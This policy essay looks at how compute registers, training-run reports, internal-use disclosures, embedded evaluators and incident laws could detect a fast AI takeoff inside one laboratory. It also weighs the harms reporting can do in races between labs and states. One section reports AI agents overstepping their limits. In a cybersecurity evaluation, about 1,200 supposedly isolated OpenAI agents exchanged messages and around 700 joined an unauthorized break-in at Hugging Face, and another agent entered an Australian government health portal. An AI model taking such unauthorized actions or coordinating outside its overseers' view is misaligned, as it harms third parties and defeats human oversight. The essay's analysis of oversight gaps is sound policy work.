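A hypothetical laboratory has a million H100 chips, all on a government register. It uses 400,000 to serve customers and 600,000 for research and development, including 60,000 for the final training run of its next model. At 40 percent of top speed, those 60,000 chips perform about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so the laboratory reports the run before it starts.

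At first, AI systems take over more of the research, writing code, running experiments and interpreting results, and the company gives them more of its research chips. The reported run goes ahead as planned, and the register stays the same. Something like this has already begun. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), a launch announcement from July, reports that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference (running models that write code for the company's own staff) grew 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, since it can't now exceed 100 percent, but the announcement gives neither the starting figure nor the current one. OpenAI also warns that such numbers don't measure research progress on their own.

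Next, the company moves half of its customer-serving chips to research, which gives research a third more compute. Customers might notice slower service or tighter limits, and investors might notice the lost revenue, but a cluster report would still list the same million chips. Even if the company stopped serving customers, its research compute would rise by only two thirds, so a long acceleration would have to come mainly from better methods.

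Better methods can improve the company's models without another large run. The company can give an existing model more reinforcement learning, let it reason for longer, or train a successor. If methods have become eight times as efficient, a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP matches one of about 7 × 10^26 under the old methods. The successor would be well ahead of the model that the company reported, even though its training run was below the American threshold. At a sixfold yearly gain, methods take about 14 months to improve eightfold, or six weeks at ten times that pace.

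Eventually the company has a reason to use its new methods in a large run. With 800,000 chips, the run would pass 10^26 FLOP in under four days. A quarterly report would usually arrive after that, and a report filed at the end of a two-week deadline would also come too late. Officials would need notice before the run began, and even then the AI systems doing the research might be far ahead of any that officials had tested.

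| Stage | Report on training runs | Register of clusters | Report on internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems do more of the research | No change | No change | A rising share of research done by AI |
| Compute moves from customers to research | No change | No change | The shift, if the company divides compute by purpose |
| Better methods, smaller runs | Nothing above the threshold | No change | A new internal model and what it can do |
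| New large run | The run, perhaps after it has ended | No change | Why the company wants the run and what it expects |

The last column assumes that the company reports honestly, often and in detail. Existing laws ask for much less.

### How laboratories divide their compute

The imaginary laboratory spends a tenth of its research compute on the final run because OpenAI spent roughly that share in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of OpenAI's $5 billion in research compute that year went into the final runs behind released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese companies, using their stock-market filings, to check whether it was unusual. Final runs took 22.6 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax, which spent $141 million in total, and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, which spent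 $216 million. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP are probably somewhat different. Chips are idle more often during experiments, because jobs fail and researchers stop to find out why. If chips reached 40 percent of top speed in final runs and 20 percent in everything else, final runs that took 10 percent of spending would account for 18 percent of FLOP. The MiniMax figure is also uncertain. About 40 percent of its estimated training cost comes from a single video model, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million.

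A newer estimate from Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference for customers, so research took about 60 percent of the total. Epoch AI based the estimate on press reports of the company's finances and calls it somewhat speculative. By the same accounting, research took about 79 percent of compute spending at MiniMax and 95 percent at Z.ai, so those companies had far less customer compute to shift to research.

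Investor-protection rules have revealed more about this division than any AI law has. Denain and Wu hope for more data if OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX list their shares. Annual accounts would arrive too slowly to be useful during a short takeoff, but they could provide a baseline from before it.

### Would scarce compute slow it down?

A laboratory has to test its ideas, and large tests need chips. If AI systems multiplied the research workforce a hundredfold while the number of chips stayed the same, most of the new researchers might spend their time waiting to use them. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, calls this one of the strongest objections to a software-driven takeoff. Ord's equation omits this problem because labor is its only research input.

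Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, include experiments as well:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, K is the compute available for research, and L is the combined labor of humans and AI systems. F combines K and L into a single amount of research effort. The exponent φ describes whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder, λ allows for duplicated work, and θ sets overall productivity. The dispute is about the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labor can replace compute in F.

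The next table shows how much research effort grows when labor grows and compute doesn't, assuming for illustration that labor and compute have equal weight.

| σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the effort | 35 times | 330 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 0 | No increase | No increase | No increase |

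If σ is above 1, efficiency grows explosively when φ + λ is greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, research effort cannot grow past a limit, and explosive growth requires φ alone to exceed 1. They find that fairly implausible, because a human team of constant size could then have produced explosive growth without AI.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily compute can substitute for researchers, from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that responds by buying far more compute per researcher is treating the two as substitutes. They got σ = 2.58 this way. But experiments near the frontier also get more expensive as frontier models grow. When Whitfill and Wu replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments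 it could support, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The same 27 observations support either the top or the bottom row of the table, depending on what counts as an experiment. The version with raw compute has better data, but taking the size of training runs into account completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if that version described research correctly.

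Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it equaled a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. An incorrect ratio would not affect their results if the true ratio were constant, but if it varied, both estimates could be wrong, particularly the one that counts frontier experiments. By Denain and Wu's figures, spending outside final runs was about nine times the spending on final runs at OpenAI and about three and a half times at MiniMax. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap between these ratios and one third, but not the large difference between the two companies.

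People who think a takeoff could get past the compute bottleneck argue that better algorithms let experiments use less compute. In the frontier-experiments model, however, better algorithms make the frontier run more efficient by the same proportion, so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can still run only as many near-frontier experiments as before. The main question is whether small experiments are reliable enough. If a test a thousandth the size of the frontier run gives a reliable answer, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. A fixed advantage wouldn't change the model's conditions for an explosion, but AI researchers might keep getting better at learning from small tests, which would keep easing the bottleneck. Nobody seems to have measured whether researchers are improving in this way.

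Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the estimates of substitution inconclusive, and Whitfill and Wu are among the co-authors. The paper tries a different route, which is to ask how much research each gain in capability buys. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models on a single scale. In the model, acceleration sustains itself if

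r × e × s > 1

where r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more index point, and s is the number of index points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. Cunningham and colleagues take r to be 1, because they have both rates at about threefold a year, and s to be 6.5. Then e has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent a point.

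Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough, although it seems to be getting stronger.

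This conclusion is fragile. The paper also cites an estimate that all improvements in method together raise efficiency tenfold a year rather than threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, r would be about 2.1 and the requirement would fall to about 7 percent a point, below 9. Faster growth in research effort would raise the requirement again, and OpenAI's 100-fold increase in coding inference suggests that effort may have grown faster. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much laboratories spend on inference for research.

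They also describe a limit that would make large runs necessary again. Past improvements in method have helped large models more than small ones. In an extreme version,

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the methods and T is the compute used in training. With T fixed at 10, capability rises from 20 to 100 as A goes from 2 to 10, and then it stays at 100 however good the methods become. A laboratory in that position would have to train a bigger model, and a run report would catch it. But companies may have developed methods that need ever larger runs because they expected to have ever larger runs. Automated researchers who were short of compute would have every reason to look for other kinds.

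### What a known compute total would tell an outsider

If labor can't replace experiments, officials can use a register of chips to estimate roughly how fast a laboratory's research could go. If they know that a laboratory has 600,000 research chips and no more on order, they can be fairly confident that its research won't suddenly become ten times faster. To accelerate further, the laboratory would have to buy more chips, divert chips from serving customers or rent chips from someone else. A government could see the purchases in sales records and ask cloud providers about the rentals.

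If labor can replace experiments, officials learn very little from the same register. With σ at 2.58, a hundredfold increase in AI labor makes research 35 times as productive on the same chips. The register would look the same whether the laboratory was progressing at last year's pace or many times faster.

Hardware visibility therefore works best if hardware would slow the takeoff anyway. Officials would most need warning if hardware didn't slow it, and they would have to get that warning from inside the company. Estimates of σ range from about 0 to about 2.6, so a careful government can't assume that chip counts will be enough.

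A survey could narrow the dispute fairly easily. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone adds almost nothing, labor and compute are complements. Managers' guesses are weak evidence compared with an experiment, but companies could provide them within a week, and outsiders now lack even those.

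### Measuring the automation of research

Anthropic has gone further than most companies in publishing a measure of AI research automation. Its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development presents an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of the company's AI research that Claude leads. That share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, with people still supervising the work.

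A list of training runs would have shown none of this steep increase. But the index has serious limits. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. It also publishes the figure voluntarily, so it could stop at any time, and its rivals have no duty to produce anything comparable.

The share also doesn't measure speed. If the 26 percent of work that Claude leads took no time and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go at most 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check what Claude does.

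OpenAI's measure is a set of tests based on its own research tasks, such as finding faults in research software and improving another model. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 percent overall, compared with 41.7 percent for GPT-5.5. Unlike Anthropic's index, which tracks what the company lets its model do, these scores measure what a model can do when asked. Individual tests look noisy, since the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra scored 14.5 percent on a task about training a small language model and Sol scored only 9.7 percent.

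Survey results also differ. Cunningham and colleagues cite gains of 1.4 to 2 times from METR's survey of technical workers, while Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues would prefer to know how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the laboratories, how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and inference, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

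*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) helps explain why one number isn't enough. In its model, better technology adds to research in two ways, by getting more AI work out of each chip and by shrinking the set of tasks that only humans can do. An index like Anthropic's gives some idea of how many tasks remain for humans but not of how much work each chip does. The model leaves out shortages of experimental compute, so it describes when AI labor can replace human labor but not whether chips would then become the bottleneck.

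The Institute for Progress wants companies to disclose information in five categories:

- the science of general AI progress;
- how well AI can automate particular research tasks;
- how far each company has automated its own research;
- how companies manage the risks of automation, including incidents;
- the documents that describe how a company wants its models to behave.

Fist and colleagues would make only the last two compulsory, and would protect whistleblowers. Companies would publish their progress toward automation voluntarily, although officials would need that figure most in a takeoff inside one laboratory. A company that had just pulled ahead would have a strong commercial reason to stop publishing it, and could legally do so.

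### Duties to report internal use and incidents

California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries address takeoff inside a laboratory more directly than a list of training runs does, because they cover models that the public never sees. But they need only cover the developer's assessment of risk, so a company that had tripled its pace of research and judged the risk acceptable could write a truthful summary without mentioning the faster pace.

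The July version of the FRONTIER Act has a similar federal duty. Lau and colleagues reported on December 1 that Obernolte had not agreed to the rewritten version, which includes disclosure and audits for AI that helps build its successors. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so Trahan could reintroduce her own version in January without him, though it would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

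The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a U.S. House bill from June 2026, deals with research automation more directly. It would require developers to tell the Commerce Department about certain events and capabilities within seven days of knowing or reasonably believing that one has occurred. One trigger is evidence that a model can materially accelerate or automate AI research, if the developer thinks this could have serious implications for national security or public safety. The bill also covers near misses, where only luck prevented an incident. Each report would have to give the date or approximate period when the developer discovered the problem, and penalties could reach $2 million a day.

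The research trigger is flawed because it applies only to a model that has shown the ability "when unprompted", and companies mostly automate research by telling models to do it. Read literally, the bill could miss a laboratory whose staff assigned nearly all of their work to AI, because every task would begin with a prompt. Commerce might read the phrase more loosely, but it would be more reliable for Congress to delete it.

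The bill would also bar governments from using the reports to regulate or take enforcement action against the developer, except to respond to risks to national security or public safety. This should encourage developers to report candidly. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it before then. Its sponsor, the Republican Nathaniel Moran, co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety with two Democrats, which may improve the chances of a successor bill.

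### Outsiders inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within an AI company and can watch its research as it happens. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to hosting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Fist and colleagues propose that CAISI, the government's testing center, place staff in the companies to learn about major research projects and internal deployments.

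An evaluator with good access could follow every stage of the hypothetical takeoff, including the shift of chips from serving customers to research. She could also ask why something had changed, which isn't possible with a reporting form. But if she is there by invitation, the company controls her access and could keep her away from the relevant team if it wanted to hide an acceleration. The value of a company's pledge to give evaluators access depends on its terms, especially whether they may warn the government without the company's permission.

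The FRONTIER Act would make a version of this compulsory by requiring licensed experts at the largest developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the experts would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce. If capability doubled every 12 days, the fastest pace considered earlier, it would grow by about 19 percent in that time, which is tolerable. Because the developer would pay the experts, the bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report each year on whether they remain independent of the industry.

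### How soon do developers notice?

All these duties depend on the company knowing what is happening inside it. Two incidents in 2026 give reason to doubt that it does. In both, AI agents did something that outsiders urgently needed to hear about, though neither incident was a takeoff.

In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. On July 20, nine days after the attack began and four days after the disclosure, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. These dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Fortune's coverage, both from August 2026.

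The agents had left plenty of evidence. METR's independent investigation, published on August 26, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. A report on training runs would not have helped, because this was an evaluation, and neither would a cluster register, because the agents ran ordinary inference on ordinary chips.

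Existing reporting laws did little better. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September, reports that California officials considered the incident below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent outside investigation. Under the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act, the attack would probably have counted as a model gaining unauthorized access. The bill excludes behavior that an evaluation deliberately elicits, unless it suggests what a model would do in deployment, but breaking into a real company is hard to fit under that exception. The bill's seven-day reporting period would have started on July 20, making the report due on July 27, more than two weeks after the attack began.

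In the other incident, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. On November 10, the government published the recommendations of a rapid review and called the disclosure of the incident inadequate, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Piper Alderman. The review made 18 recommendations, including that Australia consider requiring reports, within a fixed time, of misaligned behavior and of cyber incidents that AI agents cause. The government accepted them and announced plans for a law the same day, but it has not yet published a draft.

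Piper Alderman's commentary doesn't give dates for the agent's access, OpenAI's discovery or its disclosure, so the case is weaker evidence on timing. The dates matter because the remedy depends on them. If OpenAI knew about the access and was slow to tell the government, a legal deadline would help. If OpenAI didn't know, a deadline that starts with discovery would have changed nothing, and the remedy would be better monitoring inside the company.

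For Hugging Face, most of the delay came before discovery. If progress were ten times as fast as at the start, developers would have to report every nine days to keep officials as well informed as quarterly reports do now. A laboratory that took nine days to recognize what its own agents had done would therefore be a full reporting interval behind before it began to write. An acceleration in research may also be harder to notice than an attack on another company, because the victim of an attack complains.

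GovAI's recommendations address some of this. The brief would extend reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It would also require developers to preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an action to the agent responsible. These last two measures would speed up both the discovery and disclosure of incidents, and would help an embedded evaluator, who must work from the same records as the company.

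### What lists of runs and clusters still add

Cunningham and colleagues note that data on the training compute of models since 2024 are scarce, which makes it hard to tell how fast methods are improving. Reports on training runs would supply those data. Suppose a laboratory's new model scores 15 points higher than its last one on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A tenfold increase in training compute would normally produce that gain, at 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase. If the company reports that the run was ten times larger, its methods have hardly changed. If the run was the same size, its methods have become about ten times as efficient, and officials should find out how.

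This works only if someone tests the new model, and a laboratory in a takeoff may not release its best models. CAISI would therefore need access to unreleased models to do the calculation. It would also need to know about training runs below 10^26 FLOP, since an efficient successor might be trained with less compute than that. It would be reasonable to require a company already on the list to report the compute used to train every major internal model, whatever its size.

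A cluster register would let officials check what the company says about internal use. At 40 percent of top speed, a million H100s perform about 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. If the company reported only 9 × 10^26 across research, training and customers, more than two thirds of that capacity would be unaccounted for. Idle hardware might explain part of the gap, and officials could learn how much from power records. Without the register, they couldn't detect the gap at all. They would also know from the register where to send an emergency order and which sites to watch afterwards.

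In the earlier example, reports had no value in a takeoff inside one laboratory. That still looks about right for a bare list of runs above a threshold, but a cluster register is worth more. If an effective order would avoid a loss of 100 units and the register costs 1 unit, the register breaks even at a 1 percent chance of making an otherwise ineffective order work. That chance depends on somebody inside the company, or working alongside its staff, noticing the acceleration in time for the government to issue an order.

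## How reporting could do harm

AI companies and rival governments react to what others know, and their reactions could do more damage than a report prevents. The regret table omits this risk because it is based on the assumption that an unused report has a small cost and no other effect.

### When more information can hurt

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. Testing it costs 10 units and prevents all harm, while releasing a dangerous model untested causes 100 units of harm. She should test, because the expected loss from not testing is 20. A free and perfectly accurate report would let her test only when the model is dangerous, and her expected loss would fall from 10 to 2. If the report were pure noise, she could ignore it and test anyway, and her expected loss would stay at 10.

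Blackwell (1951) generalized this in *Comparison of Experiments*. He called one source of evidence more informative than a second if, in every decision problem, the first allows any pattern of losses that the second allows. He proved that this holds whenever one could reproduce the second source's results by adding random noise to the first's. A rational person deciding alone therefore never loses by getting free information, as long as she knows how reliable it is.

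The result can fail when other people respond. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of two competing manufacturers. Suppose the price is 12 minus their total output, and production is free. If neither can see the other's decision, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one goes first while the other watches, the leader makes 6 units, the follower's best reply is to make 3, and they earn 18 and 9. The follower knows more but earns much less, because the leader produces more, knowing that the follower will see this and cut back.

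Information can also hurt everyone at once, as Hirshleifer (1971) showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information*. In a simple version of his argument, one farmer's crop succeeds only in a wet year and another's only in a dry year. A good crop is worth 100, and both kinds of year are equally likely. If the farmers agree to share before they know the weather, each is sure of 50. If a forecaster announces the weather before they agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to share, so one gets 100 and the other gets nothing. Cautious farmers would pay the forecaster to keep quiet until they had made their deal. But if the forecast came before planting, both could choose the right crop, and this gain might outweigh the loss of insurance.

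AI companies or countries that don't know who will win a race might agree to share the benefits or slow down together. A report showing that one of them was well ahead would give the leader less reason to agree, though the same report might also help governments direct safety work where it is needed.

### A race between laboratories that can see each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. Its system works safely with probability s; otherwise, everyone suffers a disaster.

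A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 1, the team considers losing to the rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the laggard would have to reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way would be worth about s − Δ to the laggard, and letting the leader win would be worth (1 − e) × s. The leader can be as careful as it likes until the first of these exceeds the second, so it chooses

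s = Δ ÷ e

or full safety if Δ is larger than e. A narrow lead therefore makes for a reckless winner.

Suppose e = 1, μ = 2, and the two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. If both teams know these numbers, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability. The leader then chooses 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25 percent. But if the laggard's capability were 0.2, sharing the numbers would show the leader that it could choose full safety and still win, which would cut the chance of disaster from 25 percent to zero.

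The next table averages over all the capabilities the teams might have. A high μ means that differences in capability matter a lot compared with cutting corners.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
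| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when no team knows where any team stands. If each team already knows its own position, revealing the others' positions makes the race more dangerous in some rows but safer in the fourth, where enmity is low and cutting corners brings a large advantage. Revealing them makes almost no difference in the last row, because competition among five teams is already so dangerous.

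The first column of results is mostly of theoretical interest. Armstrong and his co-authors thought it resembled the situation in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's labs know a good deal about their own abilities, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns.

### When disclosure makes a race safer

In that model, the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. A team whose score is higher by d wins with probability

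1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × d))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, the team wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 77 percent if m is 6, and 98 percent if m is 20. When m is low, cutting corners gains little, so the teams are more careful.

Whether openness helps also depends on decisiveness. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. When rivals learn about each other's capabilities, those that are far apart relax, while those that are close race harder. The first effect is stronger in an uncertain race, and the second in a decisive one.

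They expect states to see a race as more decisive when they think progress will be fast. If so, openness between rivals is more likely to help in a slow takeoff and to do harm in a fast one. A public list of who is training what could be a good policy for years and then become a bad one within months. But exaggerated claims about rapid progress could also push states into cutting corners, and a record showing that training runs were growing at their usual rate might calm them.

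The paper's historical cases illustrate both effects. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States sped up its own program and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without starting a race. The missile race shows the danger of secrecy. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The United States went on to build more than 1,000.

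These cases were picked to illustrate the model, so they are weak evidence for it. A simpler lesson from the missile race for compute reporting is that a claim nobody can check may be worse than no claim.

Neither model includes a government that could use a report to make a company safer, which is the main reason for reporting. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that compulsory reports of safety tests could deter companies from speeding up at the expense of safety. It proposes giving details of training runs only to governments, but sharing information about risks and precautions with any developer that contributes its own. This would spread safety knowledge without showing everyone who is ahead. The paper acknowledges that the two kinds of information overlap, since a technique for controlling a model can also make it more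 capable.

Rivals would also learn less about who is ahead from a list of training runs than they do in the models, because the list is weaker evidence of capability. Reports on how far AI has automated a company's research would reveal more about capability, which would make them more useful to officials but also much more provocative if rivals saw them.

### Reports that only one government sees

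If reports are confidential, companies learn nothing new about one another, so reporting should not change the race between them. Companies already know quite a lot about their rivals from test scores, released products and, as the Institute for Progress argues, a shared understanding of the general science.

Reporting does give the government new information, which could matter if the government is itself in a race. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the competitors are states, and a race in which each state knows only its own capability is never safer than one in which no state knows even that. Taken literally, this means that even a perfectly confidential report could raise the danger. A government that found out its companies were weaker than it had hoped might press them to drop precautions.

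This is a real concern, but it depends on the government deciding how careful the companies are. At present the companies mostly decide this themselves, and they already know their own capabilities. The danger would grow if a government took control of its leading laboratories or tied their funding to beating a foreign rival. Either step is more likely in a fast takeoff.

Rival governments might also react to the secrecy. If China knew that the United States was collecting confidential reports and then saw new guards around a data center, it might assume the worst, much as the US Air Force did about Soviet missiles. A government could reduce this risk by deliberately sharing some facts. *The IAEA Solution*, a theoretical paper on technology races, finds that rivals can sometimes keep a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.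 *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy risky technology, is also fairly reassuring, because weak or moderately hostile laggards in its model don't use the technology unless they catch up with the leader.

Keeping reports confidential is therefore the most useful protection against a domestic race, though a smaller problem between states would remain. Officials would also have to avoid revealing a report's contents by accident. If they announced an emergency inspection of one company, every other company would learn roughly what its report contained.

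### Leaks and theft

A reporting office would hold information about several competitors in one place. A thief who broke into it might learn which data center was training a valuable model and when the run would finish. Fist and colleagues expect research secrets and model weights to become more attractive targets for foreign intelligence services, rival companies and AI agents as companies automate more of their research.

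Locations alone are not very sensitive, since satellites can find the largest sites. A list becomes more dangerous when it links a site to a tenant, a date and a description of its defenses. Belfield would have companies tell the public only whether they consider their security good enough to meet their commitments, and tell the government which of RAND's five security levels they have reached and what measures they take.

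Kolt and colleagues want any government body that receives reports to be able to protect them, and they suggest that different agencies could receive different kinds of report. The office that keeps the register of clusters, for example, doesn't need to know how they are guarded. It could also delete the link between a training run and its site when the run ends, and keep the compute total.

Officials might use the reports to trade for their own profit. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, a trader owns claims on 200 units of corn that pay out in one future and 80 that pay out in another. If she alone knows that the first future is coming, she can exchange the second set of claims for more of the first at the old price and end up with 333 units. Her gain comes entirely from the people she trades with. An official who knew about a huge training run in advance could make similar trades in the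 shares of chip companies, so anyone with access to the reports should be barred from trading on them.

The argument for collecting the reports despite the risk of leaks is that a security agency can't easily protect a training run it doesn't know about. Leaks would do more damage in a fast takeoff, because a stolen model could determine who wins and the victim would have little time to recover. In a slow takeoff, most stolen details would soon be out of date.

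### False assurance

Blackwell's result assumes that the decision-maker knows how reliable her information is. Officials who overestimate a report's reliability can make worse decisions after reading it than they would have without it, even if nobody else reacts to the report.

Suppose an official again starts with a 20 percent estimate, this time of the chance that a laboratory is in the early stages of a takeoff. An investigation costs 10 units and would avoid a loss of 100 if she is right. The laboratory then files a routine report with no new runs. Because a company can speed up its research on existing hardware, say that such a report would arrive 90 percent of the time during a takeoff and 95 percent of the time otherwise. The chance of a takeoff is now

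(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 19 percent

so the report has told her almost nothing, and she should still investigate. If she wrongly believes that only 10 percent of takeoffs would produce a routine report, she calculates a chance of about 3 percent and drops the investigation. Her true expected loss rises from 10 to 19.

This harm is larger in a fast takeoff driven by software, because a list of training runs is least informative then. It is also the strongest form of Hooker's complaint that compute is a poor guide to risk. A slow takeoff gives officials more chances to notice that models are getting much better while the reports still look routine.

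Confidentiality makes the problem slightly worse because fewer outsiders can point out what a report has missed, and a narrow scope also makes it worse. The best remedy is to ask a few more questions, especially about internal use and how compute is divided, and to state on every summary what the figures can't show. An expiry date would help if Congress had to ask, before renewing the law, whether the reports had ever changed a decision.

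### Powers that outgrow their purpose

A government with a list of large developers knows whom to inspect, tax, favor or threaten, and lawmakers could later give it the legal power to act on that knowledge. The 2023 reporting requirement was based on a national defense law, which shows how far officials can stretch an existing power.

A government bent on abuse could find the leading AI companies without a register, but it would have more trouble identifying cloud customers. If cloud providers had to report every tenant, officials could use the records to watch political opponents, journalists or foreign researchers. A high reporting threshold avoids most of this risk, because very few people rent thousands of chips for weeks.

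Lawmakers can also limit how officials use the reports, as the AI Incident Reporting Act would. The Act's exception for national security and public safety is necessary for emergencies, but it is broad enough that a court or an inspector would have to oversee its use.

Gradual expansion is a bigger danger in a slow takeoff, since agencies have years to find new uses for the data. In a fast takeoff, an emergency could justify a sudden expansion, and control over AI would be worth much more to whoever got it. Sudden expansion seems worse, because voters and courts would have little time to respond.

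An expiry date limits both dangers, but the law could then expire during a takeoff. If a law lasts three years and an 18-month takeoff is equally likely to start at any point in that period, the law has a 50 percent chance of expiring before the takeoff ends. For a six-month takeoff, the chance is about 17 percent, but Congress would have less time to renew the law. It would be safer to let the extra powers expire and keep the basic register, with a short automatic extension if the law runs out during a declared emergency.

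### Paperwork and scarce attention

A rough calculation supports Belfield's view that reporting would cost companies little. If ten employees each spend two weeks on every quarterly report, at $10,000 per person per week, the yearly cost is $800,000. That is a little over 1 percent of the $70 million that 10^26 FLOP cost in 2024. For a company that spends $9 billion a year on research compute, it is less than 0.01 percent of that spending.

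The burden is heavier for newcomers. If the price of compute halves about every two years, the same paperwork would cost more than 2 percent as much as a 10^26 FLOP run in 2026. That share is still tolerable, but it would keep rising if the threshold stayed fixed, and audits or demands for forecasts could multiply it. The best protection is to keep the reporting requirements narrow and offer a short form to companies that have just crossed the threshold.

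Reporting may also use up government attention and expertise that are in short supply. Fist and colleagues report that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on technology for verifying how AI chips are used. A reporting office that hired ten of them would take a fifth of the field away from work that might matter more. Lawmakers could also pass a reporting law, feel that they had dealt with AI, and neglect incident reports or whistleblower protection.

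Both problems are worse in a fast takeoff, when there is no time to train more experts or pass a second law. In a slow takeoff, a government can hire more people and later address whatever it left out. Congress could save some effort by putting compute reports in the same bill as incident reports, since both would use the same list of companies. The office could also have ordinary administrators maintain the register and call in the specialists only when the figures disagree.
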